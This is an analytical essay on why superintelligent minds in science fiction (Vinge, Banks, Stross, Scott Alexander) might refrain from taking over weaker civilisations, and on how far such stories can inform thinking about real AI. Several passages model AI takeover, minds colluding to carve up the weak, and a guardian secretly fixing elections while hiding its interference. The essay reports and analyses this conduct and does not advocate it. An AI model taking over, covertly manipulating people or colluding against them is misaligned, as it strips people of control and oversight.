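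Earth lies in the next region, the Slow Zone. People there think normally, but they cannot build conscious machines, and neither ships nor messages can travel faster than light. Further out is the Beyond, where ships cross space in a rapid series of jumps and computers can be conscious. The characters speak of the core as "down", and technology works better higher up, so equipment from the High Beyond works badly near the Bottom. Ships that trade near the Bottom often carry a slower-than-light engine and sleep capsules, because the boundary can shift and leave them in the Slow Zone without warning. Walton's *A Finite Future* (2011) puts the Beyond's machines at human-level intelligence, while SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* says they can be superhuman.

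The outermost region is the Transcend, where superintelligences called Powers live. A civilisation in the Beyond that becomes clever enough turns into a Power and moves there, and its old neighbours can no longer understand what it does.

### Protection without a promise

The Powers mostly leave the Beyond alone because they can't operate at full strength there, it has little that they want, and few of them stay in touch with anyone for more than about ten years. None has promised to stay away. One character compares the lower Zones to a deep ocean. The beings at the surface sometimes fish in it or poison the upper waters, but they "can't effectively reach us".

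Banks's Minds could read anyone's thoughts but choose not to, so people in the Culture have good reason to care about the Minds' character. A trader in the Middle Beyond needs to know much less about the Powers' character, because her safety depends mostly on how deep in the Zones she is. She can test this limit by taking a clever machine downwards and watching it fail. The limit also applies to every Power, ambitious or indifferent, whereas in *Accelerando* a single mind that wanted to expand could ruin a refuge that all the others were content to ignore.

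But these limits protect people only partly, because the Powers can still send things down into the lower zones. A Power called Old One builds an agent for itself in the Beyond, Pham Nuwen, out of frozen bodies from a wrecked spaceship. The Skroderiders, a species of intelligent plants, ride wheeled carts called skrodes, which also give them the short-term memory they lack. Their ancestors received the carts billions of years ago, and nobody in the Beyond understands how they work. A hostile superintelligence can use the carts to take over any rider.

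A Power that can't do much harm in the lower Zones also has no particular reason to help anyone there. In the Gizmodo interview *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, Vinge recalls a conversation in the novel in which humans ask a Power for help against another superintelligence. He paraphrases its answer as that of a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants. The Power could help, but it doesn't want a shooting match with the neighbour, so the humans will have to put up with him. Its restraint is a choice here, and it doesn't benefit the humans.

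In a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that this arrangement was impossible because a real Power would see how to rewrite the Zones whenever it liked. He thought the book's wildest assumption was that there is anything the Powers don't know. His argument is too strong as a general claim, since no amount of intelligence can change a law of nature. But it is a good objection to this novel, because the plot depends on a machine that moves the Zones' boundaries.

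### The Blight and Countermeasure

Researchers from the Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the High Beyond, open an archive billions of years old in the lowest part of the Transcend. They wake the Blight, a superintelligence that something had destroyed long before. Vinge told Gizmodo that it is "a bottom feeder", one of the few beings of its kind that try to live at the boundary. It reaches down into the Beyond by taking over whole populations and acting through them.

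One ship escapes with a family, a cargo of sleeping children and a device called Countermeasure. It lands at the Bottom of the Beyond on Tines' World, whose medieval inhabitants are packs of dog-like animals, each pack sharing a single mind. One faction kills the parents and tricks their young son, Jefri, into obtaining weapon designs for it, while his sister, Johanna, helps the rival side. Ravna Bergsndot, who works for a communications company, sets out with Pham and two Skroderiders to rescue the children. The Blight wrecks the company's base and kills Old One, which forces what it knows into Pham's brain as it dies. Fanatics who have decided that humans spread the Blight do some of the worst killing, destroying Ravna's home civilisation, which had nothing to do with it.

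In Chapter 41, the local war is over and the Blight's fleet is 45 hours away. Pham lets Countermeasure grow into his body so that he can direct it. Countermeasure draws power from the planet's sun, which goes dark, and pulls back the edge of the Slow Zone. For a short time Tines' World lies in the equivalent of the High Beyond, or even the Transcend. At first this only helps the fleet, which accelerates until it is minutes away.

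Then the Slow Zone returns. It sweeps past the fleet while the ships are still 30 light years away, and continues up into the Transcend, where it destroys the Blight. Ravna's allies had already destroyed every ship in the fleet that had a good slower-than-light engine, so the rest will take a thousand years to arrive. Pham dies with the device. In his last seconds he learns that although Old One assembled his body, his memories are real.

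Ravna thinks of Countermeasure as "a savior that was going to kill a million civilizations". Trillions of people lived above Tines' World. Ships between the stars lose their drives, and habitats that rely on intelligent machines for air are in serious danger. In the novel, the change Countermeasure makes is as permanent as the slowness around Earth. *A Fire Upon the Deep ending* (Finney, 1997) quotes a character who thinks the revenge was in some ways worse than the Blight, and compares it to burning down a village to save it.

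Finney also used the addresses on messages in the novel to estimate that the damaged region is about 10,000 light years wide. If the galaxy's disc is 100,000 light years across, that is roughly 1 per cent of its area. He notes that the Zones normally shrink at 710 metres a second. The boundary would therefore take about 420,000 years to retreat by one light year, and more than four billion years to undo a surge of 10,000 light years.

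Damien Sullivan, who posted as The Low Golden Willow (1997), replied that most of the galaxy never felt the surge, and that the Blight might otherwise have consumed the whole High Beyond. If he is right, Pham probably chose correctly. But Pham chose for a million civilisations that didn't know he was choosing, and Countermeasure, like the Eschaton's supernovae, killed those near its target as well as the target. People in the Beyond had trusted the boundary because no mind could talk its way past it, but Countermeasure moved it in an afternoon.

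### Who might have built the Zones

Pham says that Countermeasure "was designed by something beyond the Powers". He means the device, not the Zones, but whoever built a machine that can move the Zones might have made them too. He wonders whether the device is signalling to "Cloud People", and feels that something very far away has heard him. Other characters have their own theories, and the novel confirms none of them.

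Walton treats it as settled that superhuman minds divided the galaxy. The best support for this comes from outside the book. Feynman (1997) reported asking Vinge, who confirmed that he had meant the Zones to be artificial, made by something as far above the Powers as the Powers are above us. Vinge added that nothing in the novel depends on this. His working notes for the climax, published later, include the idea that the Zones must be sentient. The notes are weaker evidence because Vinge warns in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that they are often inconsistent and record problems he solved in other ways.

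Readers have proposed two reasons why someone might have built the Zones. Sullivan thinks the builders wanted to contain the Blight and to protect young civilisations, using the Slow Zone and the Beyond as nurseries. He admits that he can't explain the Unthinking Depths, and that the builders might only have adapted a natural structure. Finney objects that the Zones are overkill for this purpose. The Beyond would keep people reasonably safe from the Powers and still let them travel between the stars, so he would have extended it to the core. He argues that the Slow Zone makes life much poorer in most of the places where anyone can think at all.

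The other proposal is that the Zones protect the Cloud People, intelligent clouds of gas near the galactic centre. Finney asked how clouds could think in a place where nothing else can. Sullivan answered that an artificial mechanism could tell a gas cloud from a brain. That is possible, but there is very little in the book to suggest that the clouds exist. If they do, the preserve was built for them and not for humans, and its builders would have limited what everyone in the Slow Zone can think and make in order to keep others away from the clouds.

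Under either theory, the Powers still can't come down, but only because a stronger party has decided to keep them out, and it could change its mind. That party, which nobody has met, would also have interfered heavily with Earth by imposing a ceiling on its technology. People in the Slow Zone can't ask for the limit to be relaxed, and most of them don't know it is a limit.

### What Vinge wanted, and a joke about computers

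The singularity that Vinge predicted in his 1993 essay made it hard for him to write about people in spaceships. In an interview with SFmag (2012), he said he had wanted a cosmology whose stories "did not need to confront the Technological Singularity directly". The Zones confine the singularity to part of the galaxy, so characters can live near it without going through it. In 2003 he told Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge*, that the Zones were "a very tunable restriction on progress". An author can choose how intelligent the machines in a scene are by changing where in the galaxy it is set.

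Vinge told McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". He told Gizmodo that they rest on a magical assumption and that in reality we are probably all in the Slow Zone. He can hardly have meant by this that superhuman minds are impossible, since he still expected people to build them. He may have been thinking of the limit set by the speed of light.

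The computer scientist Pearlmutter (1997) found a more playful explanation. In the novel, a ship carries a *one-time pad*, a list of random digits as long as the message it hides. No amount of calculation can break such a code, but someone has to deliver the digits. When Pham asks why people don't use public-key cryptography, which needs no delivery, they laugh at him because it isn't secure in the Beyond.

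Faster computers wouldn't explain this. A codebreaker who has to try every key 100 binary digits long, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, at a trillion a second would need 40 billion years. If everyone's computers become a million times faster, the search takes only 40,000 years, but the sender can bring it back to 40 billion by adding 20 digits to the key, which takes almost no extra work. The sender loses only if the codebreaker's work stops doubling with each added digit. If the work grew as the cube of the key's length, a 100-digit key would take a million steps to break and a 120-digit key would take 1.7 million.

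Pearlmutter concludes that computers in each Zone can solve a different class of problem in a reasonable time. This also explains why ships can't travel faster than light in the Slow Zone, where they can't finish the calculation required before each jump soon enough. He thinks Vinge "was basically making a joke" by basing a universe on theoretical computer science instead of physics. The reading fits the clue about codes very well, and Vinge taught in a department of mathematics and computer science. It fits minds less well, because humans who move to the Beyond don't become geniuses, although their computers improve enormously.

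### Life under the ceiling

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, some 30,000 years before the first novel. Its human characters know nothing about the Zones. After thousands of years of trying, nobody has built a thinking machine or a faster-than-light ship, and they call these hopes the Failed Dreams. Their best systems are very old ones that people have patched and combined, and "programmer-archaeologist" is a profession. Walton points out that most of the characters don't mind these limits. They want to make a living, fall in love and raise children.

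They do mind when civilisation collapses, which happens repeatedly. The younger Pham Nuwen belongs to the Qeng Ho, interstellar traders who sleep through voyages that take decades or more. He dreams of an empire that could stop worlds from falling back into barbarism. At Namqem, a rich and well-educated solar system, he tries to prevent one such collapse.

Vinge told the libertarian newsletter Prometheus (1999) how things go wrong in Namqem without an invasion or a resource running out. Its people keep making their economy more efficient, knowing that this leaves less and less slack, while interest groups accumulate special rules that make everything harder to change. As an invented example, suppose a habitat has 100 essential systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If each has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the chance that the habitat loses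 any of them is about 1 per cent. If managers remove the backups to save money, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

Pham may have saved a few billion lives at Namqem. Vinge remarked that a perfect rescue would only have put the place back on course for the same disaster. He thought that a society stuck at one level of technology, with nowhere for its people to go, might always be hard to sustain, though he said he didn't know. The novel can't settle the question, because over-optimisation and special privileges could also ruin a society that is still advancing, and civilisations in the Beyond die too.

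The ceiling protects people in the Slow Zone from the Powers, but it also makes slavery more useful. In the main story, a Qeng Ho fleet and a fleet of Emergents, who come from a dictatorship, reach a planet of spider-like aliens at the same time. The Emergents attack, both fleets lose the means to leave, and the Emergents take charge. They use a controlled disease to produce Focus, a state in which a person cares about only one task. Focused people translate languages and run systems with a skill that no machine in the Slow Zone can match. Pham, hiding among the prisoners, sees that Focus could hold his empire together, but he gives up the empire when he understands what it would do to people. With help from the Spiders and some of the Focused translators, he defeats the Emergents and begins freeing their slaves.

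People can leave the Slow Zone by travelling far enough outwards in a slow ship to reach the Beyond, and the humans of the first novel descend from settlers who did. But this is of little use to people who don't know which direction to go. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, Pham chooses the wrong direction for his next voyage. SF Encyclopedia notes that the whole novel happens close to the boundary with the Beyond, where the Spiders' great inventor, Sherkaner, would have found the machines he dreamed of.

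In the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), Ravna and the rescued children are stranded on Tines' World under the same limits, and the remains of the Blight's fleet are on their way. Vinge told Gizmodo that Ravna's library holds thousands of years of study on how to rebuild a fallen civilisation, including which stages one can skip. She gives the Tines simple telephones that all depend on her grounded starship, so a single failure there could disable every phone. Some of the children, now grown, doubt her account of the Blight and suspect that Countermeasure was the real disaster. They lost machines that were almost part of their own minds, and they have only her word that the loss was necessary.

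Clute (2020), in his *Introduction* to the first novel, traces the Zones to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the Earth drifts out of a field that has slowed every brain on the planet since the time of the dinosaurs. Within days animals begin to reason and ordinary people become geniuses. Many people can't bear the change, and the economy falls apart because hardly anyone will do dull work. The first starship accidentally re-enters the field, and its brilliant crew can't understand their own controls until it drifts out again. Anderson's humans eventually leave for the stars, where they plan to give other species a little discreet help. They leave the Earth to the animals and to people like Brock, a farmhand once considered simple who now has about the intelligence of an ordinary person before the change.

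## Why a stronger mind would go on holding back

Vinge's Powers stay out of the Beyond because they can't function properly there. Most of the other stronger minds in these stories could take whatever humans have, so they need a reason not to, and that reason has to last for centuries. The stories give five reasons: the values a mind's makers gave it, its curiosity, how little it loses by sparing people, pressure from its equals, and fear of something stronger.

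### Five motives

In Banks's fiction, the Minds hold back mainly because of the values built into them. When an interviewer asked him whether gods would really be like the Minds, Banks answered "If we're lucky", according to The New Atlantis. The argument is that a mind made to be fond of people will want to stay that way, because a later version that didn't care would let down the people it cares about now. Fetlińska cites Banks's short story "Descendant", in which an intelligent spacesuit carries its owner's body for 34 days after his death, although the suit would travel faster without the body. The suit attributes this to sentiment.

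Fondness is much less certain to survive growth. A spacesuit on one journey stays more or less the same, but a mind that lives for thousands of years has to grow or it will repeat itself. Vinge asks what fellow-feeling such a mind, looking back, could have with the one it used to be. If it can lose sympathy for its younger self, it can lose sympathy for people too. Fondness also does more to stop a mind from destroying people than to stop it from interfering to help them. Banks told Strange Horizons that the Culture stays in the material universe to make it a better place, because Subliming would be "a selfish act". The same wish to help leads Contact to interfere in other societies' politics.

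Curiosity gives a mind a different reason to hold back, but only if leaving people alone is the best way to learn about them. People are most surprising when nobody steers them. Yet scientists who study mice seldom leave them alone, and a mind that could copy a whole city might study the copy and take the original apart for materials. In *Excession*, the *Sleeper Service* poses its sleeping passengers in scenes from famous paintings, and it always asks their permission out of courtesy rather than curiosity.

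A stronger mind may also give up little by sparing people, as Stross's minds would by sparing the Earth if they needed only sunlight. But this protects people only if the mind has some other reason to keep them, and only until sparing them requires a larger sacrifice. A householder may ignore a wasps' nest for years because it is no trouble, then clear it out when she needs the attic.

Minds of equal strength may restrain one another. Banks admits that a machine that does nothing but copy itself turns up in his galaxy now and then, but he doubts that it would last long against minds with "a more rounded wit", who would only want to adjust its software a bit and make friends. The argument relies on equals using their strength on behalf of the weak. They could instead divide the weak among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland in the late 18th century because none of them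 would let another take it alone.

Finally, a mind may fear that something stronger is watching how it treats the weak. This motive could restrain even the strongest known mind, but only if that mind believes that such a judge exists, can see what it does and cares about the weak. In the online discussion *acausal normalcy*, one writer points out that a being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in cooperating, but adds that even very powerful beings will be unsure of their rank.

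### A simple condition

These motives fit together in a simple condition. A mind holds back while

V + P > G

where V is the value it places on the preserve, P is the penalty it expects others to impose if it takes over, and G is what it would gain by taking over. Values and curiosity raise V, equals and judges raise P, and cheapness means that G is small. P allows for uncertainty, so a rival that would do 10 units of damage, and has an 80 per cent chance of acting, counts as 8. With invented numbers, the arrangement can break in several ways:

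| Situation | V | P | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 > 10, holds |
| The mind comes to care less about people | 1 | 8 | 10 | 9 < 10, breaks |
| Matter becomes scarce | 6 | 8 | 15 | 14 < 15, breaks |
| The rival dies or leaves | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 < 10, breaks |
| Humans start building a superintelligence | 6 | 8 | 15 | 14 < 15, breaks |

In the last row, the mind has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 units to the humans' project, so stopping them is worth an extra 5 units. Human progress can also protect people, because their ability to hit back adds to P. But a half-finished superintelligence already gives the mind a reason to attack and can't yet defend anyone, so people may be in the most danger shortly before they become strong.

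The arrangement can also fail through several small changes together. If V falls to 5, P falls to 6.5 and G rises to 12, it fails by half a unit, although it would have survived any one of those changes alone. People inside the preserve would probably see no warning, because a mind behaves the same whether it holds back by a narrow margin or a wide one.

The condition covers only taking over, and a mind might weigh meddling separately. Suppose that secretly fixing an election would gain it 3 units and reduce the preserve's value to it by 2. If there is a 10 per cent chance that others would notice and impose a penalty of 8, its total expected loss is 2.8, which is less than the gain. It would fix the election but still not take over the planet.

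A mind that treats the preserve as a fixed obligation doesn't calculate whether it is worth keeping, which is part of the appeal of rules like Asimov's. Vinge objects that any rule strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than one without it, so people competing with one another would build the unrestricted kind.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

In his 1993 essay, Vinge credits I. J. Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He couldn't find where Good had written it, and had only a clear memory of hearing about it in the 1960s. He calls it a wonderful, paradoxical idea and says most of his friends don't believe it, because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

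The difficulty is that nobody in the chain returns a favour. Following the ordinary Golden Rule can benefit you because the other party may reciprocate. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes a version that won a tournament of game strategies: cooperate first, then treat others as they treat you, but be ready to forgive. The wolves of Isle Royale can't return a ranger's favour, and a being above the ranger gains nothing from the wolves' good health. The same work describes what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the Tin rule, which is to follow the Golden Rule with superiors and do as you like to inferiors. The Tin rule is easier to follow than Good's, and works just as well unless superiors care how you treat those below you.

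The Roman philosopher Seneca gave almost the same advice about slaves in the first century. In the translation *On Master and Slave*, he tells his reader to treat inferiors "as you would be treated by your betters", because ranks can change. He says that in the massacres of Marius's day, men of high birth who were on their way to becoming senators ended up as shepherds and caretakers. In another translation of the letter, *Live kindly with your servants* (2023), he imagines his reader protesting, "But I have no master!" and replies that the reader may have one yet. The advice was sound when war or piracy could enslave almost anyone. A superintelligence is unlikely to become a human's servant, but it might meet something stronger than itself.

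That possibility gives a mind some reason to follow the rule. Suppose a mind must give up a billionth of what it owns to spare people, and a judge would take everything from a mind that hadn't spared them. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of meeting such a judge is greater than one in a billion. If the mind must give up half of what it owns, the chance has to be greater than one in two. But there could also be a judge that punishes mercy. The mind would have to estimate how much likelier the first judge is than the second, and if it has met neither, it has very little evidence for that estimate.

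### A bargain with an older brother

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), first written roughly five years earlier, gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on a kind judge. A machine called 9-tsiak wakes near the centre of a galaxy with the goal of maximising a quantity called A. Within milliseconds it works out that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that an older one could easily destroy it. It therefore simulates the older mind, the Older Brother, to negotiate terms of surrender in advance. The Older Brother is frightened too, because it also woke up thinking it was unlikely to be the first.

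The LessWrong page *acausal trade* describes deals of this kind, in which the parties cooperate because each can somehow predict what the other will do. Each must also think there is some chance that a suitable partner exists. In the story, 9-tsiak agrees to three terms:

1. It will share values or divide territory with any other superintelligence it meets, however weak, as long as that one has made the same commitment.
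2. It will spare any living species that might one day build a superintelligence.
3. It will send such species no signals or probes, and will hide its large engineering works from them.

At first 9-tsiak refuses to spare the species, because "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The Older Brother replies that if it exists, it will destroy any mind that would not have spared its makers.

The agreement between existing minds is sensible insurance for any mind that might turn out to be the weaker party. But one of Alexander's readers points out that this reasoning depends on diminishing returns. A mind that values every extra paperclip as much as the first would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of a whole universe of paperclips than a guarantee of half a universe of them.

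Humans would depend on the promise to spare species, which is much harder to defend. A reader, Loquat, objects that any mind reasoning this way already exists, so nothing it decides can undo its own creation. Such a mind might do better to make peace with the minds that could hurt it and conquer everyone who hasn't built one yet. Loquat calls this the "market collusion" theory of AI, and it resembles what happened to Poland. The Older Brother's threat is supposed to prevent it. But a mind that carried out the threat would have to fight a conqueror that may have grown stronger through its conquests, all for the sake of beings who never existed. The bargain works only if enough minds would carry out the threat to deter the rest.

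The story ends on Earth in 2114, where a superintelligence called the Demiurge has existed for sixty years. A man named Alban asks it what happened to all the aliens who should have reached Earth by now, and it answers, "I DID". Older minds had left the Earth alone for the sake of the mind humans would one day build. When Alban goes out into the evening, the first fake star appears in a fake sky, so people apparently live in a world the Demiurge simulates. The bargain protected them only because they would build the Demiurge, and now that it exists, they depend on its values.

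### The object that judges the Minds

The object in *Excession* can serve as a test of Good's rule, because it puts the Minds in the position of the inferiors. It is a perfectly black sphere that seems to be older than the universe, and the Minds can learn almost nothing about it. As the Affront's stolen fleet approaches the object, the *Sleeper Service* deploys 80,000 warships of its own. The object sends a destructive wave towards the *Sleeper Service*, and stops only when the ship desperately transmits a complete copy of its own mind.

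In the epilogue, the object turns out to be conscious. It acts as a bridge for beings who travel between universes. It has also been assessing whether the civilisations it meets are ready to learn about an existence beyond their own, and it decides that they aren't.

The Minds that lured the Affront into war fail Good's rule, because they would not want the object to do the same to them for their moral improvement. A conspirator might answer that it would want to be stopped if it ever began torturing its neighbours, but even then it would presumably want a warning first. However, Banks doesn't make Good's rule the object's standard, and the object may simply have disliked the warships. He once compared some of these Minds to barbarian kings with the promise of gold in the hills, so their failing is as likely to be greed as deceit.

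A verdict like this one can't improve anyone's behaviour, because the Minds don't know they are being tested, never learn the result, and lose only something they didn't know they could have. The verdict also covers everyone, including the Affront's victims and the Minds that opposed the plot. A judge adds to P only if minds expect it to judge them, and a mind that expects a collective verdict may decide that its own good conduct won't change the outcome. The object is also a poor example of Good's rule, since it nearly destroyed a ship with people aboard.

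### One guardian or many

A single guardian has no equals to fear, so unless it believes in a judge, P is close to zero and people depend entirely on how much it values them. Several equal guardians can watch one another, as the Minds do when they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts, but there are also more of them that could go wrong. If each guardian has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of turning against the preserve, the chance that at least one of 50 turns in a century is about 40 per cent. On average, 50 guardians produce 50 times as many defectors as one, so they must stop 49 out of every 50 defectors to keep people as safe as they would be with a single guardian.

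Banks uses the same asymmetry to argue that space will eventually be free. The forces of repression "need to win every time", while the rebels need to win only once. Like the forces of repression, the guardians of a preserve need to win every time, because a single defeat could be the end of the people they protect.

Having many guardians protects people better against a defector that wants the Earth's rock than against one that wants them dead. To get the rock, the defector has to dismantle the planet and keep the material, and the other guardians can interrupt the work or take the material back. To kill everyone, a single attack may be enough. One of Alexander's readers remarks that even humans can make hydrogen bombs, and expects attack to remain much easier than defence. Punishing the attacker afterwards doesn't bring anyone back, and the threat of punishment deters only a mind that has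 something to lose.

The guardians must also differ enough that their failures are independent. If all 50 are copies of one design, an experience that leads one to abandon its restraint may lead the rest to do the same, leaving none to object.

Minds that start out equal may also become unequal. Suppose that maintaining the preserve slows a guardian's growth from 3.1 per cent a year to 3 per cent, while a neighbour contributes nothing. After about 700 years the neighbour will be twice the guardian's size, and the guardian's threats will be much less effective. The guardians could prevent this by making every mind in the region contribute a share of the resources needed, including those with no interest in people, but they would have to impose this requirement while they were still strong enough to enforce it.

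## What the stories can show about real AI

Novelists decide how their guardians behave, so a novel can't show whether real machines would refrain from interfering. People who write about AI still use these stories in three ways. Some treat a story as a forecast of what will probably happen. Others use it to test their values by asking whether they would want to live in its world. A story can also show that an idea is coherent, meaning that its parts can all be true together.

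A forecast needs evidence that the events are likely, and every extra detail makes them less so. If a plot depends on ten independent developments, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. A test of values doesn't need probabilities, but it needs a fair account of how people would live, including those who would complain. To demonstrate coherence, a story's ending has to follow from its premises. "With Folded Hands" does this well because the humanoids follow their directive and still take everything from the people they serve. That is enough to refute the claim that a machine built to protect people must be safe for them. *The Matrix* does this badly because its machines use people as a source of energy, when they would get more by burning the food that keeps those people alive.

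### Why stories make poor forecasts

Yudkowsky argued against forecasting from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He says that when advanced AI came up, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They would ask whether building a clever AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if asking about a real war in 14th-century Italy, though they didn't believe the films were prophecies.

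Yudkowsky's main objection is that a novelist can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, but a novelist has to pick one and describe it in detail, down to the colour of the heroine's earrings. Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. By his rough figures, a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to establish, and 98 of those are needed just to show that it deserves consideration. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all the evidence needed. The question also turns the discussion towards who would win a war, and away from how many kinds of mind people could build.

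Yudkowsky himself once treated fiction as evidence. Somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. Blumenthal can show only what Vinge chose to write, which may have had little to do with what Vinge expected. For example, a reader who took Vinge's Zones of Thought novels as a forecast would have concluded the opposite of what he believed about superhuman minds.

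Novels are also a biased sample of possible futures, because a novel needs human characters who matter. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots. Suppose people keep some say over events in only 100 of 1,000 possible futures. If authors write one novel about each of half of those futures and one in a hundred of the rest, they will produce 50 novels in which people have a say and nine in which they don't. People would then have a say in 85 per cent of the novels but only 10 per cent of the futures.

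Preserves that work are also underrepresented in fiction, because a planet that stronger minds leave in peace for ten thousand years gives a novelist little plot. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a forum post that readers were discussing in 2025, complains that everything interesting in Banks's books happens outside the Culture. The number of fictional guardians that betray people is therefore no better as a forecast than the number of people who survive.

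Authors also can't make a character cleverer than they are, except by saying that it is. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* remarks that Banks couldn't really write superintelligences because he had only a human brain to work with. The Minds' blunder on Chel, for example, is one that a human could think of and other humans could understand.

### What a worked-out story can expose

The best defence of using stories is that a novelist has to decide things that an abstract argument can leave out. Writing the scene in which Aurora wants to cook exposes a problem with the instruction to "guard men from harm" that is easy to miss in the abstract. *Learning from counterfactuals* mentions a related idea, which the writer Wei Dai calls "fictional insight", that a story can make readers think of a possibility they had never considered. Evidence for that possibility then has to come from elsewhere.

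Working through a specific case can reveal what a general argument assumes. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if superintelligence arrived safely, people used it well, and machines could do everything better than people can. One of his answers is sport. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* tests this answer on weightlifting. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell each athlete exactly how much they would lift in a year. A few people with the best genes would compete to follow the ideal programme most closely, and one might lose the gold medal because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. The example shows that Bostrom's answer assumes nobody would know the results in advance.

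The reviewer's favourite idea in the book is one that Bostrom mentions only in passing, a zone without the machines that would otherwise rescue people, where climbing Everest would be dangerous again. This is a human preserve that people enter by choice. The difficulty is what the machines should do if a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets coming. If they save her, the danger was never quite real, and if they don't, they are letting someone die who is begging for help. The reviewer suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, then wonders whether zones without one should be legal.

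*Deep Utopia* contains several stories, but none is clearly set in the utopia, which the reviewer considers an important failure. If nobody can tell a story about people living well there, perhaps nobody has really imagined it. Trying to tell such a story is a useful test, but failing doesn't prove much, because a very good, contented life can be dull to read about.

A novelist can also hide an assumption by making it true in the story. The Culture's machines pass on their fondness for people through thousands of years of redesign because Banks wrote them that way. Readers can check for this by changing one assumption and seeing whether the ending still follows, as Arnold did when he added one expansionist mind to *Accelerando*.

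Bostrom mostly uses his stories to test values. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) quotes his description of the exercise as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions reveal what our values are made of. In one story, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The heater has no preferences, so the trustees give it an AI, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater had asked, early on, to be changed back. A guardian that could raise humans to its own level would likewise have to decide whether to accept a refusal.

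*Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes another of Bostrom's stories from a footnote. Advanced visitors reach Earth and announce that the most important thing is to preserve its ecosystem in its natural splendour, including the predators, by which they mean human psychopaths. The story puts people in the position of the moose on Isle Royale, so readers who admire non-interference can check whether they would still admire it if they were the prey.

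Hammerton complains that Bostrom rarely reaches a verdict. Bostrom suggests that intense and beautiful experiences might make up for a lack of purpose, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. His readers may discover what they would miss in a solved world without learning how much it should count.

### Protector god, gatekeeper and zookeeper

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes twelve possible futures after people build a superintelligence or fail to. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. Three of them resemble the arrangements in these novels.

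The *protector god* is an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI that maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Asimov's Machines work much the same way. An AI could fit this summary while secretly arranging every election, because the summary requires only that people feel in control.

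The *gatekeeper* interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Like Stross's Eschaton, it has a single prohibition, but this one limits the people living under it much more. They have plenty of robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress is blocked forever, presumably because too much research would lead towards another superintelligence.

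The *zookeeper* keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. On the strict definition of a zoo, though, their feelings don't affect whether they are in one. The protector god can also watch anyone it likes, and its people can presumably go only where it lets them. The main difference may be that the zookeeper's humans know what has happened to them.

Tegmark's scenarios work best as a test of values, and the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) used them that way by asking readers which they preferred. But readers who relied on the short summaries were told how people in some scenarios feel. The summaries say that the zookeeper's humans are miserable and that most people under a "benevolent dictator" approve of it. A fairer test would describe the terms of each scenario and let readers decide how they would feel. The list corrects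 some of the bias in novels by including a future in which AI gets rid of humanity by a method that people don't understand.

### The Culture as a model

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes how AI could improve the world if all goes well. Early on, he warns that a science-fictional tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. Near the end, he admits to breaking his own rule and turns to *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture beats the ruler of a cruel empire at the empire's own game. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy".

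The match is worth nothing as evidence, because Banks chose the winner. Amodei also has an argument that doesn't depend on the novel. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and it is then hard to deny other people's children the same protection. He thinks many small judgments like this one tend to add up to the rule of law and democracy. He may be right, but the novel is an awkward illustration, because fairness and autonomy won partly because the Culture's agents blackmailed their player into going.

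Other technology leaders admire the same books. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, report that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the Culture series the best picture of life after human-level AI, and that Elon Musk has described himself as a "utopian anarchist" of Banks's kind. They argue that the novels make rule by superintelligent machines sound attractive while playing down the loss of democratic control. The quotations are evidence that these men like Banks, but not that he changed anything they built, and Boucher and McAvan don't claim that fiction determines what the industry does. But they are right to criticize how the novels treat democratic control. Anyone who offers the Culture as a goal should explain who could overrule a Mind, and Banks's answer is mostly that nobody would need to.

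The forum post that calls the Culture a dystopia draws the opposite conclusion from the same novels. It describes citizens trapped in a "sugar bowl" they don't notice. Readers who disagree this sharply may have learned something about their own values, but the two sides can't both be using the novels as a blueprint.

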